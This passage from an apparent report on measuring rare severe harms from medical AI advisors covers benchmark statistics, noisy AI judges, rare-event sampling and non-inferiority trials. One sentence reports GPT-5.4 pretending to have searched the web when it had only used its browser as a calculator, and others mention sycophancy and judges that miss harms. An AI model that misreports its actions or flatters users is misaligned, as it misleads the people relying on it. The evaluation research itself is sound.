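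A measure of stability can also mislead. The compressed Qwen3 abandoned only 5% of its correct judgements, fewer than any of the four large models. Shen and colleagues attribute this to how little information it was taking in. An approver who used only this measure would have ranked one of the least capable models near the top.

*Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (Draelos, Afreen and colleagues, 2025) tested four chatbots on 222 questions worded as people type them into a search engine, such as "How should I treat pregnancy acne?" Physicians graded the answers without knowing which chatbot had written them. They judged 5% of answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet unsafe, and 13% of those from GPT-4o and Llama. "Unsafe" covered any advice that could hurt someone who followed it, from minor harm to death, and only one physician judged each question. The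 researchers collected nearly all the answers in late 2024, and developers have since replaced these models several times, so the rates don't describe current models.

### An impressive average with no severity grades

Microsoft's work on MAI-DxO shows how much a strong headline result can leave out. In MAI-DxO, several AI models act as a panel of doctors, proposing diagnoses and debating which tests to order. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) accompanied a paper on the system in *Science* in October. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025) describes the benchmark, which turns 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into simulated consultations. The system has to request each piece of information before it commits to a diagnosis.

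MAI-DxO got 83% of these cases right. Physicians got 36% right with reference materials and 22% without, according to the Korean news report *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026). On a separate set of emergency cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and physicians scored 47%.

Microsoft AI's *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* describes a benchmark that measures diagnostic accuracy and spending on tests. Neither figure shows how dangerous the wrong diagnoses were. MAI-DxO missed 17% of the cases, or about 52. Some of those patients might have received the right treatment anyway, because the mistaken diagnosis was a closely related disease, while others might have gone home with a condition that could kill them. The spending figure doesn't distinguish between these errors either, because skipping a test saves money whether or not the patient needed it.

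Even so, the gap is wide enough to suggest that MAI-DxO would make fewer dangerous mistakes than these physicians on these cases. The physicians with references were wrong 64% of the time. MAI-DxO would make as many dangerous errors as they did only if such errors were almost four times as common among its mistakes as among theirs. That is possible, but in the radiology study the high-risk share of wrong answers barely changed.

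However, the comparison favors the AI. The physicians were generalists, and 박 notes TechCrunch's objection that specialists or teams normally handle cases this hard. The simulation also did not establish what would have happened to patients, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). The accuracy gap might be small against a specialist team, and an approver would then need to know how severe each side's errors are.

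### Can anyone grade severity reliably?

A defender of plain accuracy scores can reply that severity grades are too unreliable to replace them. Experts can often settle whether a diagnosis was right, but they have to guess how badly a patient would have fared if someone had acted on a wrong one. Wu and colleagues themselves call judgements of severe harm "inherently noisy".

Wu and colleagues report that physicians' three ratings agreed for 95.5% of actions, but they counted ratings as agreeing if they fell within a three-point range. Scores of 7, 8 and 9 for the same action would count as agreement, even though the paper classes omitting an action scored 7 as a mild harm, 8 as a moderate harm and 9 as a severe one. The figure shows that physicians agreed on what to do, but they may still have disagreed on how much a mistake would matter.

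The benchmark counts an error as severe only if all three physicians call it severe. This keeps one alarmist rater from inflating the count, but it also lets one lenient rater downgrade an error to moderate, so the benchmark probably misses some errors that most specialists would call severe. The raters worked mainly at academic medical centres, and doctors elsewhere might judge severity differently.

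The share of omissions depends heavily on the scoring method. Wu and colleagues found that their AI grader was very strict and often counted an action as missing if the plan only implied it. Many omissions involved counselling or follow-up, which a doctor answering a colleague's question might reasonably leave to the colleague. The scoring may also undercount errors of commission. Draelos and colleagues criticized OpenAI's HealthBench because it penalizes unsafe advice only if a clinician listed it beforehand, and there are endless ways to give bad advice. NOHARM has a longer list, but a dangerous suggestion that isn't on it could also escape a penalty. Both problems inflate the share of omissions, so the 80% figure is better evidence that omissions are common than of their exact share.

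Plain accuracy doesn't avoid the dispute over severity, because it treats every wrong answer as equally bad, which hardly any doctor would defend. Disagreement over severity also affects the absolute rates of severe error more than the rankings. Wu and colleagues removed whole categories of action from the scoring, including counselling, and the order of the models barely changed. They also tried graders from different companies, and the Claude and Gemini graders still gave OpenAI's models the highest marks. An approver can therefore rely on severity grades to tell a system with severe errors in 3% of cases from one with severe errors in 25%. The grades are much less reliable for separating 5% from 6%, or for predicting how many people a system would hurt.

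## How many cases must be tested to bound a rare harm?

If an advisor makes no severe errors in a test, its rate of severe errors is probably below some limit, which depends on the number of cases, but it may not be zero. To rule out a rate of 1 in 10,000, a tester needs about 30,000 cases without a severe error. This result holds only if the cases are independent, the grader catches every severe error, and the questions resemble the ones users will ask.

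### The rule of three

Suppose an advisor makes a severe error in a share p of cases. Each case avoids one with probability 1 − p, so

chance of no severe error in n independent cases = (1 − p)ⁿ

The upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%. Any higher rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

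upper bound ≈ 3 ÷ n

Drug-safety specialists call this the rule of three and use it when a trial has recorded no cases of a suspected side effect. It has appeared in the medical literature since 1975, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*.

After 100 cases with no harm, the true rate of harm could still be 3%. The safest system in the 100-case NOHARM benchmark had a rate of 2.9%, and a system with that true rate would have about a 5% chance of causing no harm in 100 cases.

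Even a harmless advisor has an upper bound of 3% after passing 100 cases, so the bound is not an estimate of the rate. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that the rule can make a side effect that nobody observed in trials look more common than it is.

If the test does turn up a failure, the tester needs more cases to reach the same bound.

| Harm rate to rule out | Cases needed with no failures | With one failure | With two failures |
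|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 | 630 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 | 6,300 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 | 63,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 million | 4.7 million | 6.3 million |

If a test finds one failure, the developer can't fix it, rerun the same cases and report a clean test, because the fix adjusted the advisor to pass those cases. If a physician needs ten minutes to grade an answer, 30,000 answers take 5,000 hours, or about two and a half working years, and three million take 250 working years. The same calculation applies to clinical trials, with patients in place of graded answers.

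The 95% standard is only a convention, and high stakes may justify a stricter one. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, derives the number of cases from the relative severity of the two possible mistakes. Suppose an approver thinks an advisor's harm rate is equally likely to be 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 2,000, and considers releasing it at the higher rate 100 times as bad as needlessly delaying it at the lower rate. The approver should then wait until the odds against the higher rate reach 100 to 1, which takes about 9,200 cases without any harm. Testing 520 cases without finding harm, the size of one widely used safety benchmark, would lower the probability of the higher rate only from 50% to about 44%.

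### Why repeated answers count for less

A tester with only 100 questions could ask each one 300 times and collect 30,000 answers. All 30,000 count as separate tests if failures occur at random, but if the advisor always fails the same patients, a test with no failures still can't rule out that 3% of patients would get dangerous advice every time.

For an advisor with both kinds of failure, statisticians approximate the value of the repeats with

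effective number of cases = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

where n is the total number of answers, m is the number per question, and ρ is the correlation between answers to the same question. However many times the tester repeats a question, it never counts for more than 1/ρ cases.

In NOHARM, differences between cases accounted for 50% to 85% of the variation in results. If ρ for severe errors falls in the same range, 1,100 answers to eleven versions each of 100 cases provide about as much information as answers to 116 to 183 independent cases.

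Rewording the same questions many times can make a benchmark much larger while adding little information. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark of maintenance advice for industrial equipment, has about 45 variants of each rule. The correlation between variants of the same rule is about 0.9, so the benchmark provides about as much information as 130 independent questions, roughly a fortieth of the number it contains. Kaur cautions that this correction is approximate and recommends modelling the correlation directly when calculating a final bound.

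Questions from the same hospital or database may also resemble each other. No analysis of a single-source benchmark can show how much results would vary between sources, according to *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026). All of NOHARM's cases come from Stanford Health Care, so its results can't show how much error rates would differ at a rural clinic.

Developers don't always publish enough detail for an outsider to make these corrections. Kaur gives the example of the model card for Claude 2, an older Anthropic model. Anthropic collected five answers to each of 328 prompts and reported that four prompts had produced a harmful answer. That puts the share of prompts that produce a harmful answer between 0.33% and 3.09%. But users receive individual answers, and the published figures aren't detailed enough to calculate what share of those are harmful.

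### Judges that make mistakes

Because expert grading is slow, testers often use a language model as the judge. Its accuracy has two parts, sensitivity (the share of harmful answers it flags) and specificity (the share of safe answers it passes).

Suppose 1 answer in 10,000 is severely harmful, and the judge flags every harmful answer but also 1% of the safe ones. In 10,000 answers, it will flag the harmful one and about 100 safe ones. Counting every flagged answer as harmful would put the harm rate at about 1%, roughly a hundred times too high.

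*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes a standard correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With the correct specificity of 99%, the corrected rate is 1 in 10,000, or 0.01%. If the tester believes the specificity is 99.1%, the corrected rate is 0.11%, eleven times the true rate. At 98.9%, it falls below zero. To measure specificity with a standard error of 0.01 of a percentage point, testers would have to label about a million safe answers, which is far more work than grading the original 30,000 by hand.

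Negative rates occur in practice. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) applied the correction to an audit of invented recommendations. For one catalogue, the specificity estimate was based on three labels, and three of the four corrected rates fell below zero.

Judges of medical answers can have much lower specificity than the one in this example. In *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026), the judge flagged 44% of 120 clinical answers as unsafe, while a majority of the clinicians rated 6.7% unsafe. Only 15% of the judge's flags were correct.

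False alarms are manageable if people check every flag and there aren't too many to check. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of 30,000 answers, reviewers have about 300 to read, which takes 50 hours at ten minutes each. If it flags 44%, they have 13,200 to read, which takes 2,200 hours.

Missed harms are a worse problem, because reviewers never see the answers that the judge passed. If the judge catches a share s of severe errors, and reviewers find that none of its flags are real, then

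upper bound ≈ 3 ÷ (s × n)

*Catching One in Five* (2026) found that a judge of AI agents that handle transactions caught only about a fifth of the defects. With a judge that weak, 30,000 answers without a confirmed failure rule out only failure rates above 1 in 2,000. The Rogan–Gladen correction doesn't help, because if the judge never raises false alarms and flags nothing, the corrected rate is zero however many harms it misses.

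Sensitivity is also hard to measure when harmful answers are scarce. One validation set in the clinical study contained seven unsafe answers, and the judge caught all seven. By the same reasoning as the rule of three, the judge could still miss up to 35% of unsafe answers.

Testers can plant errors when real ones are scarce. In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026), a benchmark's own grader caught 91% of the faults planted in the work of clinical AI agents. But it passed all 38 runs in which the agent had skipped a necessary laboratory check, a failure hidden by its high average sensitivity. A majority vote of AI judges caught 87% of the faults, and adding a rule-based checker raised this to 97%.

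The skipped checks were omissions, and *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) describes how judges of AI-written clinical notes also miss omissions. This is a serious weakness because most of the severe errors in NOHARM were omissions. A list of required actions, like NOHARM's, makes omissions easier to catch, but physicians have to prepare one for every case.

AI judges tend to make the same mistakes, so adding more of them helps less than adding independent judges would. The panel in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) provided about as much information as two independent judges. Asking one judge repeatedly helps even less. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that ten ratings of the same item provided only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) warns that a judge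 may also miss the same problems as the advisor it grades, especially if both come from the same family of models.

### Importance sampling

When bad answers are rare, a tester who samples at random spends nearly all the effort on good ones. Importance sampling draws answers from a different distribution in which bad answers are more common, then reweights them to correct for the change. For one question and k sampled answers,

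estimated rate = (1 ÷ k) × the sum over i of h(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ) ÷ q(xᵢ)

Here p(xᵢ) is the probability that the real advisor writes answer xᵢ, and q(xᵢ) is that answer's probability in the other distribution. The judge's verdict, h(xᵢ), is 1 for a bad answer and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the probability of a bad answer is 1 in 10,000 from the real advisor and 1 in 10 from the other distribution. A sample of 500 answers from the other distribution will contain about 50 bad ones, each with a weight of 1/1,000. The estimate is 50 × 0.001 ÷ 500, or 1 in 10,000. With 500 answers from the real advisor, the tester would have a 95% chance of seeing no bad answers.

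Angell and colleagues sampled from modified copies of the models they were testing. This method needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers to match the estimates from ordinary sampling, and it could estimate rates near 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers. They checked the estimates against 10,000 answers per question from ordinary sampling. That check is weak for the rarest events, because 10,000 answers would contain about one bad answer at that rate.

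Most of that work used requests for help with wrongdoing, but Angell and colleagues also estimated rates of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and hallucination (making up facts). They gave two small models 20 leading questions for each trait. One was about the mating habits of the Pacific tree octopus, which does not exist. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as ordinary sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was larger for sycophancy, the rarer trait.

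These rates apply to one exact wording of a question. When Angell and colleagues had harmful requests paraphrased without changing their meaning, the estimated rates sometimes changed by several orders of magnitude. Importance sampling therefore helps to find rare harmful answers to a given question, but the tester still needs many different questions to find the patients most likely to receive such answers. The method also requires access to the model's weights, which an outside approver may not have.

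It can also fail without warning. Suppose half of an advisor's dangerous answers recommend an overdose and half overlook an emergency, but the other distribution makes only the overdose recommendations more common. Most samples will then contain no overlooked emergencies, so the estimate will usually be about half the true rate. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, call this under-coverage and warn that it can make an estimate collapse even when the sample contains many bad events.

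Yang and colleagues tested a newer version of the method on more than 300 events with independently estimated probabilities, some as low as 1 in a billion. For one group of events rarer than 1 in 10 million, it was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling. For events this rare, 95% of estimates made with 128 samples each were typically within a factor of about 16 of the true rate. But the models were small, and a computer could check exactly whether each event had occurred, which is much easier than judging medical harm.

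*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of a rare event in stages, without using model weights. For example, a probability of 1 in 10,000 can be the product of four steps of 1 in 10, each of which is easy to measure. The method needed as few as 200 evaluations. It worked on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for excessively long answers, where length gives a smooth scale for defining the stages. Medical harm has no such scale unless a judge can reliably grade near misses.

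A tester can also oversample the questions that seem most dangerous. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, suggest this for failures too rare to appear in a random sample. Oversampling makes failures easier to find, but it may not tighten the bound if the test finds none. Suppose emergencies are 1% of use, and a tester grades 5,000 emergencies and 5,000 routine questions without a failure. If the approver could assume that routine questions are safe, the overall bound would be about 1 in 170,000. That assumption is risky, because a seemingly routine question about a headache may come from someone having a stroke. Without it, the bound is about 1 in 1,700, worse than the 1 in 3,300 from a random sample of 10,000.

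### Forecasting from the riskiest questions

Some questions are much more likely than others to produce a bad answer, and the worst one in a million may be far riskier than any in the test. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict how risky it will be. Their method is based on extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to predict the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records. It works as follows:

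1. For each test question, estimate the probability p of a bad answer and convert it to a score, s = −ln(−ln p). A riskier question has a higher score.
2. Take the ten highest scores. For each, find the share of test questions that score at least as high.
3. Fit a straight line through these ten points: ln(share) = a × s + b, where a is negative.
4. Extend the line to the score that only one question in n would exceed, sₙ = −(ln n + b) ÷ a. (The paper prints this formula with the sign of b reversed.) Convert it back to a probability, pₙ = exp(−exp(−sₙ)).

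The line is straight if the highest scores follow a Gumbel distribution, one of three shapes that the extremes of many distributions tend towards. For example, if the riskiest question in 100 has a 0.1% chance of getting a bad answer and the riskiest in 1,000 has a 1% chance, the line predicts a 4.6% chance for the riskiest in 10,000 and 13% for the riskiest in 100,000.

Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 questions to forecast the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000 questions. In their main experiments, on requests that models should refuse, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was about fifty-fold, so some forecasts must have been much further off. An approver who relied on this method would have underestimated the highest risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

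In another experiment, closer to ordinary use, Jones and colleagues wrote 100,000 sets of instructions that gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet different roles, including medical ones. They forecast how likely the worst set was to make the model choose an undesirable action in multiple-choice questions. The average error was 5 percentage points. Approvers most need a forecast when no instructions in the test have made the undesirable action the more likely choice, and in those cases the average error rose to 14 points.

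Fitting a line to only ten questions makes the forecast sensitive to which questions are in the test. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) addresses this problem by training AI agents so that their worst cases are easier to forecast.

No published study appears to have tested importance sampling or extreme-value forecasting on health advice. The sycophancy results are probably the closest, since an advisor that tells worried patients what they want to hear may talk them out of seeing a doctor. But those results come from small models and a few dozen questions.

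### When real questions differ from the test

Both methods, like the rule of three, can describe risk in real use only if the test questions resemble the ones users will ask. Kaur points out that without this assumption, a test that finds no harm places no upper limit on the harm rate after release. Suppose pregnant patients ask 2% of real questions and the advisor gives dangerous answers to 1 in 100 of those, but the test includes no pregnant patients. The overall rate of dangerous answers is then at least 1 in 5,000, even if the advisor passes a million test cases.

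One remedy is to test on real questions. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI took past ChatGPT conversations and had a new model write the next reply. They used these replies to forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehavior after release, and most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the actual rates. For GPT-5.4, however, the method was no more accurate overall than assuming no change from the previous model, although it did better on the behaviors that changed most.

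One forecast for GPT-5.4 was that, in 1.7 of every 100,000 conversations, the model would use its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for information. The actual rate was 35.2 per 100,000, about 21 times the forecast. Williams and colleagues attribute most of that error to differences between the test software and the real product. Realistic questions are therefore not enough if the advisor's tools or settings during the test differ from those in the real product.

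Outside testers rarely have access to a company's private conversations. When Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, the typical error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. That is accurate enough to tell a common problem from a rare one. But these errors were for behavior that an AI grader could recognize, and the results don't show how well the method would predict severe medical harm.

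Past conversations also can't represent uses that don't exist yet. Williams and colleagues had to leave out conversations with attached files, so their sample would miss a patient who uploads a blood test. A feature that links medical records will let people ask questions they couldn't ask before, and some evidence about those questions can come only from monitoring after release.

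## What can a non-inferiority trial show about severe harm?

A non-inferiority trial can show that any extra harm from an AI advisor stays below a stated limit when compared with, for example, care from a family doctor. Unlike a benchmark, which counts mistakes in written advice, a trial can count what happens to patients. But rarer harms need larger trials, so a trial planned around a common outcome is usually far too small to detect a rare one.

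### How the trial works

Most trials aim to show that a new treatment is better than an old one. A non-inferiority trial aims to show only that the new treatment is not much worse, which may be enough if it is cheaper or easier to get. To test an AI advisor this way, researchers would:

1. Choose the comparator, such as usual care from a family doctor.
2. Choose the outcome, such as the share of patients whose treatment fails within two weeks.
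3. Set the non-inferiority margin, the largest loss the trial aims to rule out, before anyone sees results.
4. Assign patients to the two groups at random and count the failures in each.
5. Subtract the comparator's failure rate from the AI's, and calculate a 95% confidence interval, the range of true differences that fit the data reasonably well.
6. Declare the AI non-inferior if the whole interval lies below the margin.

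Suppose treatment fails in 20% of patients under usual care, and the margin is 5 percentage points. With 1,350 patients in each group, the interval extends about 3 points on either side of the observed difference. There are four possible results:

| AI's failure rate minus usual care's | 95% interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| −4 points | −7 to −1 | The AI is better |
| 0 points | −3 to +3 | The AI is non-inferior |
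| +2.5 points | −0.5 to +5.5 | Inconclusive, because a loss of more than 5 points remains possible |
| +9 points | +6 to +12 | The AI is worse by more than the margin |

A larger trial, with 5,400 patients per group, might give an interval from +1 to +4. The AI would then be non-inferior, because the interval lies below the margin of 5, but also clearly worse than usual care, because the interval lies above zero. FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016) includes a case like this among the successful results, so "non-inferior" doesn't mean "as good as".

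The lack of a statistically significant difference does not make a product non-inferior. If ten of 50 patients fail in each group, the observed difference is zero, but the confidence interval runs from about −16 to +16 percentage points. The International Conference on Harmonisation (ICH), through which drug regulators agree on common standards, stated in its statistical principles (Federal Register, 1998) that it is inappropriate to infer non-inferiority from a non-significant result.

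### Where the margin comes from

In drug trials, the margin depends on how effective the comparator is. If a standard drug cures 10 percentage points more patients than a placebo, a new drug that cures 10 points fewer than the standard may be no better than the placebo. The FDA therefore derives the margin in two stages. M1 is the comparator's whole effect, estimated cautiously from earlier trials. M2 is the largest loss of that effect that would be acceptable for patients, and the trial usually has to rule out a loss that large.

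The FDA set such a margin when it evaluated reteplase, a clot-dissolving drug for heart attacks. In earlier trials, the older drug streptokinase had lowered the death rate by 2.6 percentage points compared with placebo. The lower end of the 95% confidence interval was 2.1 points, which the FDA used as M1. It decided that a new drug should keep at least half of this benefit, so M2 was 1.05 points. The reteplase trial ruled out a death rate that much higher than streptokinase's, and the FDA approved the drug, although the margin allowed for about one extra death per 100 patients.

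Death rates after heart attacks were falling, however, so a fixed number of points would have become too generous. For a later drug, tenecteplase, the FDA used a relative margin. The comparator, alteplase, had cut the risk of death to at most 0.78 of the risk on placebo. Keeping half of that benefit meant a risk of at most 0.89, so

largest acceptable ratio of deaths, tenecteplase to alteplase = 0.89 ÷ 0.78 = 1.14

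The upper limit in the trial was 1.104, so tenecteplase passed.

Whether the margin is set in percentage points or as a ratio matters even more for rare harms. If the comparator severely harms 1 patient in 10,000, even a margin of half a percentage point would allow the AI to severely harm 51 in 10,000.

Regulators often ask for evidence that a new drug keeps at least half of the old drug's benefit, partly for practical reasons. The FDA acknowledges that demanding more would make many heart trials impossibly large, even where a stricter margin might make clinical sense. The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) is stricter. It says that if no feasible trial can rule out an important loss, sponsors should admit this instead of picking a margin they can achieve. It also rejects "half the effect" as a clinical justification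 in itself, because half of a large benefit may be a large loss.

The two agencies also disagree about whether other advantages can justify a wider margin. The FDA allows some flexibility if a new drug has fewer serious side effects or another important advantage. The EMA does not accept assumed advantages as a reason to widen the margin when planning a trial, and advises sponsors to demonstrate them in the trial. The EMA's approach seems safer for AI advisors. Nearly every developer can say its product is faster, cheaper or available at night, so these claims could justify a wider margin for almost any product.

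M1 is hard to calculate for an AI advisor. It would be the amount of harm that a doctor's advice prevents compared with no advice, and researchers can't ethically deny seriously ill people a doctor to measure it. The FDA accepts historical evidence where the effect is very large, for example if 10–20% of patients recover untreated and 70–80% recover with treatment. That might work for advice about emergencies, but not for advice about pain, anxiety or insomnia, where even effective drugs often fail to beat a placebo in trials. For many of the questions people ask a chatbot, the approver would have to set a margin without knowing how much good a doctor's advice does.

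### Why careless trials can pass

In a trial meant to show that a treatment is better, most mistakes hurt the sponsor because they obscure the difference it hopes to find. Obscuring the difference helps the sponsor of a non-inferiority trial, and according to the ICH principles in the Federal Register, many flaws push such a trial towards a finding of equivalence.

Suppose an AI advisor raises the failure rate from 20% to 28% when doctors follow it, an increase well beyond the 5-point margin. If doctors in the AI group consult it for only one patient in five, the expected difference shrinks to 1.6 points. With 1,350 patients per group, the confidence interval would typically run from −1.5 to +4.7 points, and the AI would pass. This is a realistic worry because many physicians in Wu and colleagues' randomized study barely used the chat window they were given.

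A developer could fairly reply that the trial measured the product's effect as doctors use it, provided that use stays the same after release. But if doctors come to rely on the advisor more, its effect will grow towards the 8 points that the trial missed. Leaving out the patients whose doctors ignored the advisor doesn't solve this problem, because doctors may consult it mainly for their hardest cases.

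The difference also shrinks if doctors in the comparison group use chatbots on their own, or if patients who get bad advice from the AI see another doctor in time. The EMA describes a similar problem in drug trials, where patients on the weaker drug may take more of some other medicine and so appear to do just as well.

Unrecorded harms have the same effect. If severe harm affects 1% of one group and 2% of the other, but researchers record only half the cases in each, the measured difference falls from 1 percentage point to half a point. FDA's *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001), another ICH guideline, says that a trial can rule out a side effect only if it would have detected the effect had it occurred. To check this, it suggests including a drug known to cause the side effect. It would be unethical to give patients an advisor known to be dangerous,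 but researchers could test whether the trial's reviewers catch planted harms, as testers do with AI judges.

### How many patients a rare harm requires

If the AI and the comparator truly have the same rate p, and the margin is M, then

patients per group ≈ 10.5 × 2p(1 − p) ÷ M²

The number 10.5 is (1.96 + 1.28)². The 1.96 gives an advisor whose true loss equals the margin at most a 2.5% chance of passing, and the 1.28 gives an advisor that is truly as good as the comparator a 90% chance of passing (90% power). The last column of the table shows how many cases of each outcome to expect in a group of 1,350.

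| Outcome | Rate in both groups | Margin | Patients needed per group | Expected cases among 1,350 patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment failure | 20% | 5 points | 1,350 | 270 |
| Severe error | 1% | 0.5 points | 8,300 | 13.5 |
| Rare severe harm | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 (the rate may double) | 210,000 | 0.14 |

A trial large enough to assess the common outcome gives little information about rarer ones. With 1,350 patients per group and a severe-error rate of 1% in both, the confidence interval for the difference would extend about 0.75 percentage points on either side of zero, so the trial could not rule out a rise from 1% to 1.7%. For the harm that affects 1 in 10,000 patients, there is a 76% chance that neither group would have a case. Even if the AI made this harm ten times as common, the AI group would still have about a one-in-four chance of having no cases.

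The last row of the table is easier to understand by counting harms instead of patients. To rule out a doubling, the trial needs about 21 harms in each group, however rare the harm is. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, that requires 210,000 patients per group. Ruling out a 20% increase takes about 525 harms per group, which requires more than five million patients per group at the same rate.

The required size would fall if the AI were safer than the comparator. If it halved the rate of a harm that otherwise affects 1 in 10,000 patients, about 70,000 patients per group would be enough to rule out a doubling. A developer who is confident that its product prevents severe harm can therefore plan a smaller trial, but the trial will probably be inconclusive if the developer is wrong.

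A trial needs more patients if researchers randomize doctors instead of patients, because patients of the same doctor tend to have similar outcomes. The correction is the same as for repeated benchmark questions. If each doctor treats 100 patients and the correlation between those patients' outcomes is only 0.01, the trial needs about twice as many patients.

Recruiting this many people might be feasible for a consumer chatbot, since 420,000 participants would be about 0.14% of the 300 million people who bring health questions to ChatGPT each week. Finding out what happened to them would be harder, because a chatbot company doesn't normally learn that a user has died or gone to hospital.

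According to the ICH principles in the Federal Register, trials rarely provide conclusive evidence of safety. The principles recommend reporting confidence intervals for side effects instead of relying on significance tests, because a wide interval shows how little a few cases can establish.

### Designs that target severe harm

The most direct remedy is to give severe harm its own margin. The EMA recognizes "non-inferior safety" as a trial objective, with a margin based on how much extra risk is acceptable, and gives trials of drugs' effects on the heart as an example. The FDA's 2016 guidance doesn't provide such a margin because it covers only effectiveness and expressly excludes safety. To set the margin, somebody has to decide openly how many extra severe harms to tolerate. The trial also needs many more patients, 8,300 per group instead of 1,350 in the example above.

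Researchers can reduce the number of patients a trial needs by using a composite outcome, which counts any of several bad events. Suppose 1% of patients suffer severe harm, and 5% suffer either severe harm or an unplanned hospital visit. A trial to rule out a 50% increase needs 8,300 patients per group if it measures severe harm alone, but only about 1,600 if it measures the composite.

However, common events in a composite can hide rare ones. If the AI doubled deaths from 0.1% to 0.2% but cut hospital visits from 4.9% to 4.7%, the composite would improve from 5.0% to 4.9%. Leaving events out can be just as misleading. The ICH guideline on control groups notes that clot-dissolving drugs prevent deaths from heart attacks but cause some strokes. A stronger drug might look better if the trial counted only deaths, and worse if it counted both deaths and disabling strokes. A composite is most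 useful when its parts are about equally serious and the trial also reports each one separately.

Another option is to enroll mainly high-risk patients, which trial designers call enrichment. Suppose the harm of 1 in 10,000 falls entirely on 1% of patients, such as those taking a dangerous combination of drugs. Their risk is then 1 in 100, and about 2,100 of them per group would be enough to rule out a doubling. Recruiters would have to screen about 420,000 people to fill both groups, as many as the ordinary trial would enroll, but checking a medication list costs far less than following a patient for months. Enrichment works only if the researchers already know who is at risk. The trial would not measure harms to everyone else, and the advisor's average benefit may also differ in the high-risk group.

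A trial can also require the AI to be better on benefit and non-inferior on harm. This suits a decision that weighs the two, because a good average can't make up for failing the test on harm. With 8,300 patients per group, a trial could rule out a half-percentage-point rise in a harm that affects 1% of patients, and would also have about a 90% chance of detecting a fall in treatment failures from 20% to 18%. The AI's chance of passing both tests would be about 82% if the two results were independent. The harm test determines the size of the trial, so also requiring proof of benefit adds little to the cost.

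Passing these tests shouldn't lead automatically to approval. The EMA says a result within the margin does not by itself settle whether a product's benefits outweigh its risks. A trial might rule out a 0.5-point rise in severe harm and still show that the rise was probably 0.3 points, and an approver should take that into account.

### Decline through successive comparators

Safety can decline over time if each new product only has to be shown to be not much worse than the previous one. Suppose doctors make severe errors in 1% of cases. The first AI advisor makes them in 1.2% and passes a trial against doctors that allows a rate up to half a percentage point higher. The second makes them in 1.4% and passes the same kind of trial against the first. If this pattern continues, the fifth advisor makes severe errors in 2% of cases, twice the rate of doctors, although every product passed a valid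 trial.

In a non-inferiority trial with 8,300 patients per group, an advisor whose true error rate is 0.2 percentage points higher than a comparator's 1% has about a 46% chance of passing. If it fails, the developer can try again with a slightly different version.

Under this method, each product need not be worse than the last, and AI models have generally been improving, as the newer NOHARM results suggest. Safety is more likely to decline when developers have a reason to give some of it up, such as saving money by switching to a cheaper model.

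The usual protection is to keep comparing new products with a strong, well-understood standard. The EMA prefers the best available treatment as the comparator when a trial compares a product's effectiveness or safety with existing options. The FDA wants a comparator whose effect earlier trials have established, and when similar drugs differ considerably, it suggests using the one with the largest effect. For AI advisors, an approver could set the limit on severe harm relative to the original standard and require every later product to stay within it. In the example, the third advisor's true error rate of 1.6% would exceed a limit of 1.5%, so it would be very unlikely to pass.

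Even a fixed standard can perform differently over time. Doctors who use AI every day may do better or worse than the doctors in the original trial. Drug trials have the same problem, and the FDA gives the example of ACE inhibitors, which prolonged the lives of people with heart failure in older trials. Patients now take other effective drugs as well, so nobody knows whether ACE inhibitors still add as much. An old AI model is easier to keep unchanged as a reference than medical practice is, but only if its developer continues to run it.

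### The MASAI mammography trial

The MASAI trial in Sweden tested AI support for breast cancer screening, with missed cancers as the main concern. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) describes how 105,934 women were randomly assigned to two groups. In the comparison group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the AI group, software assigned each mammogram to one or two radiologists and helped them detect cancers.

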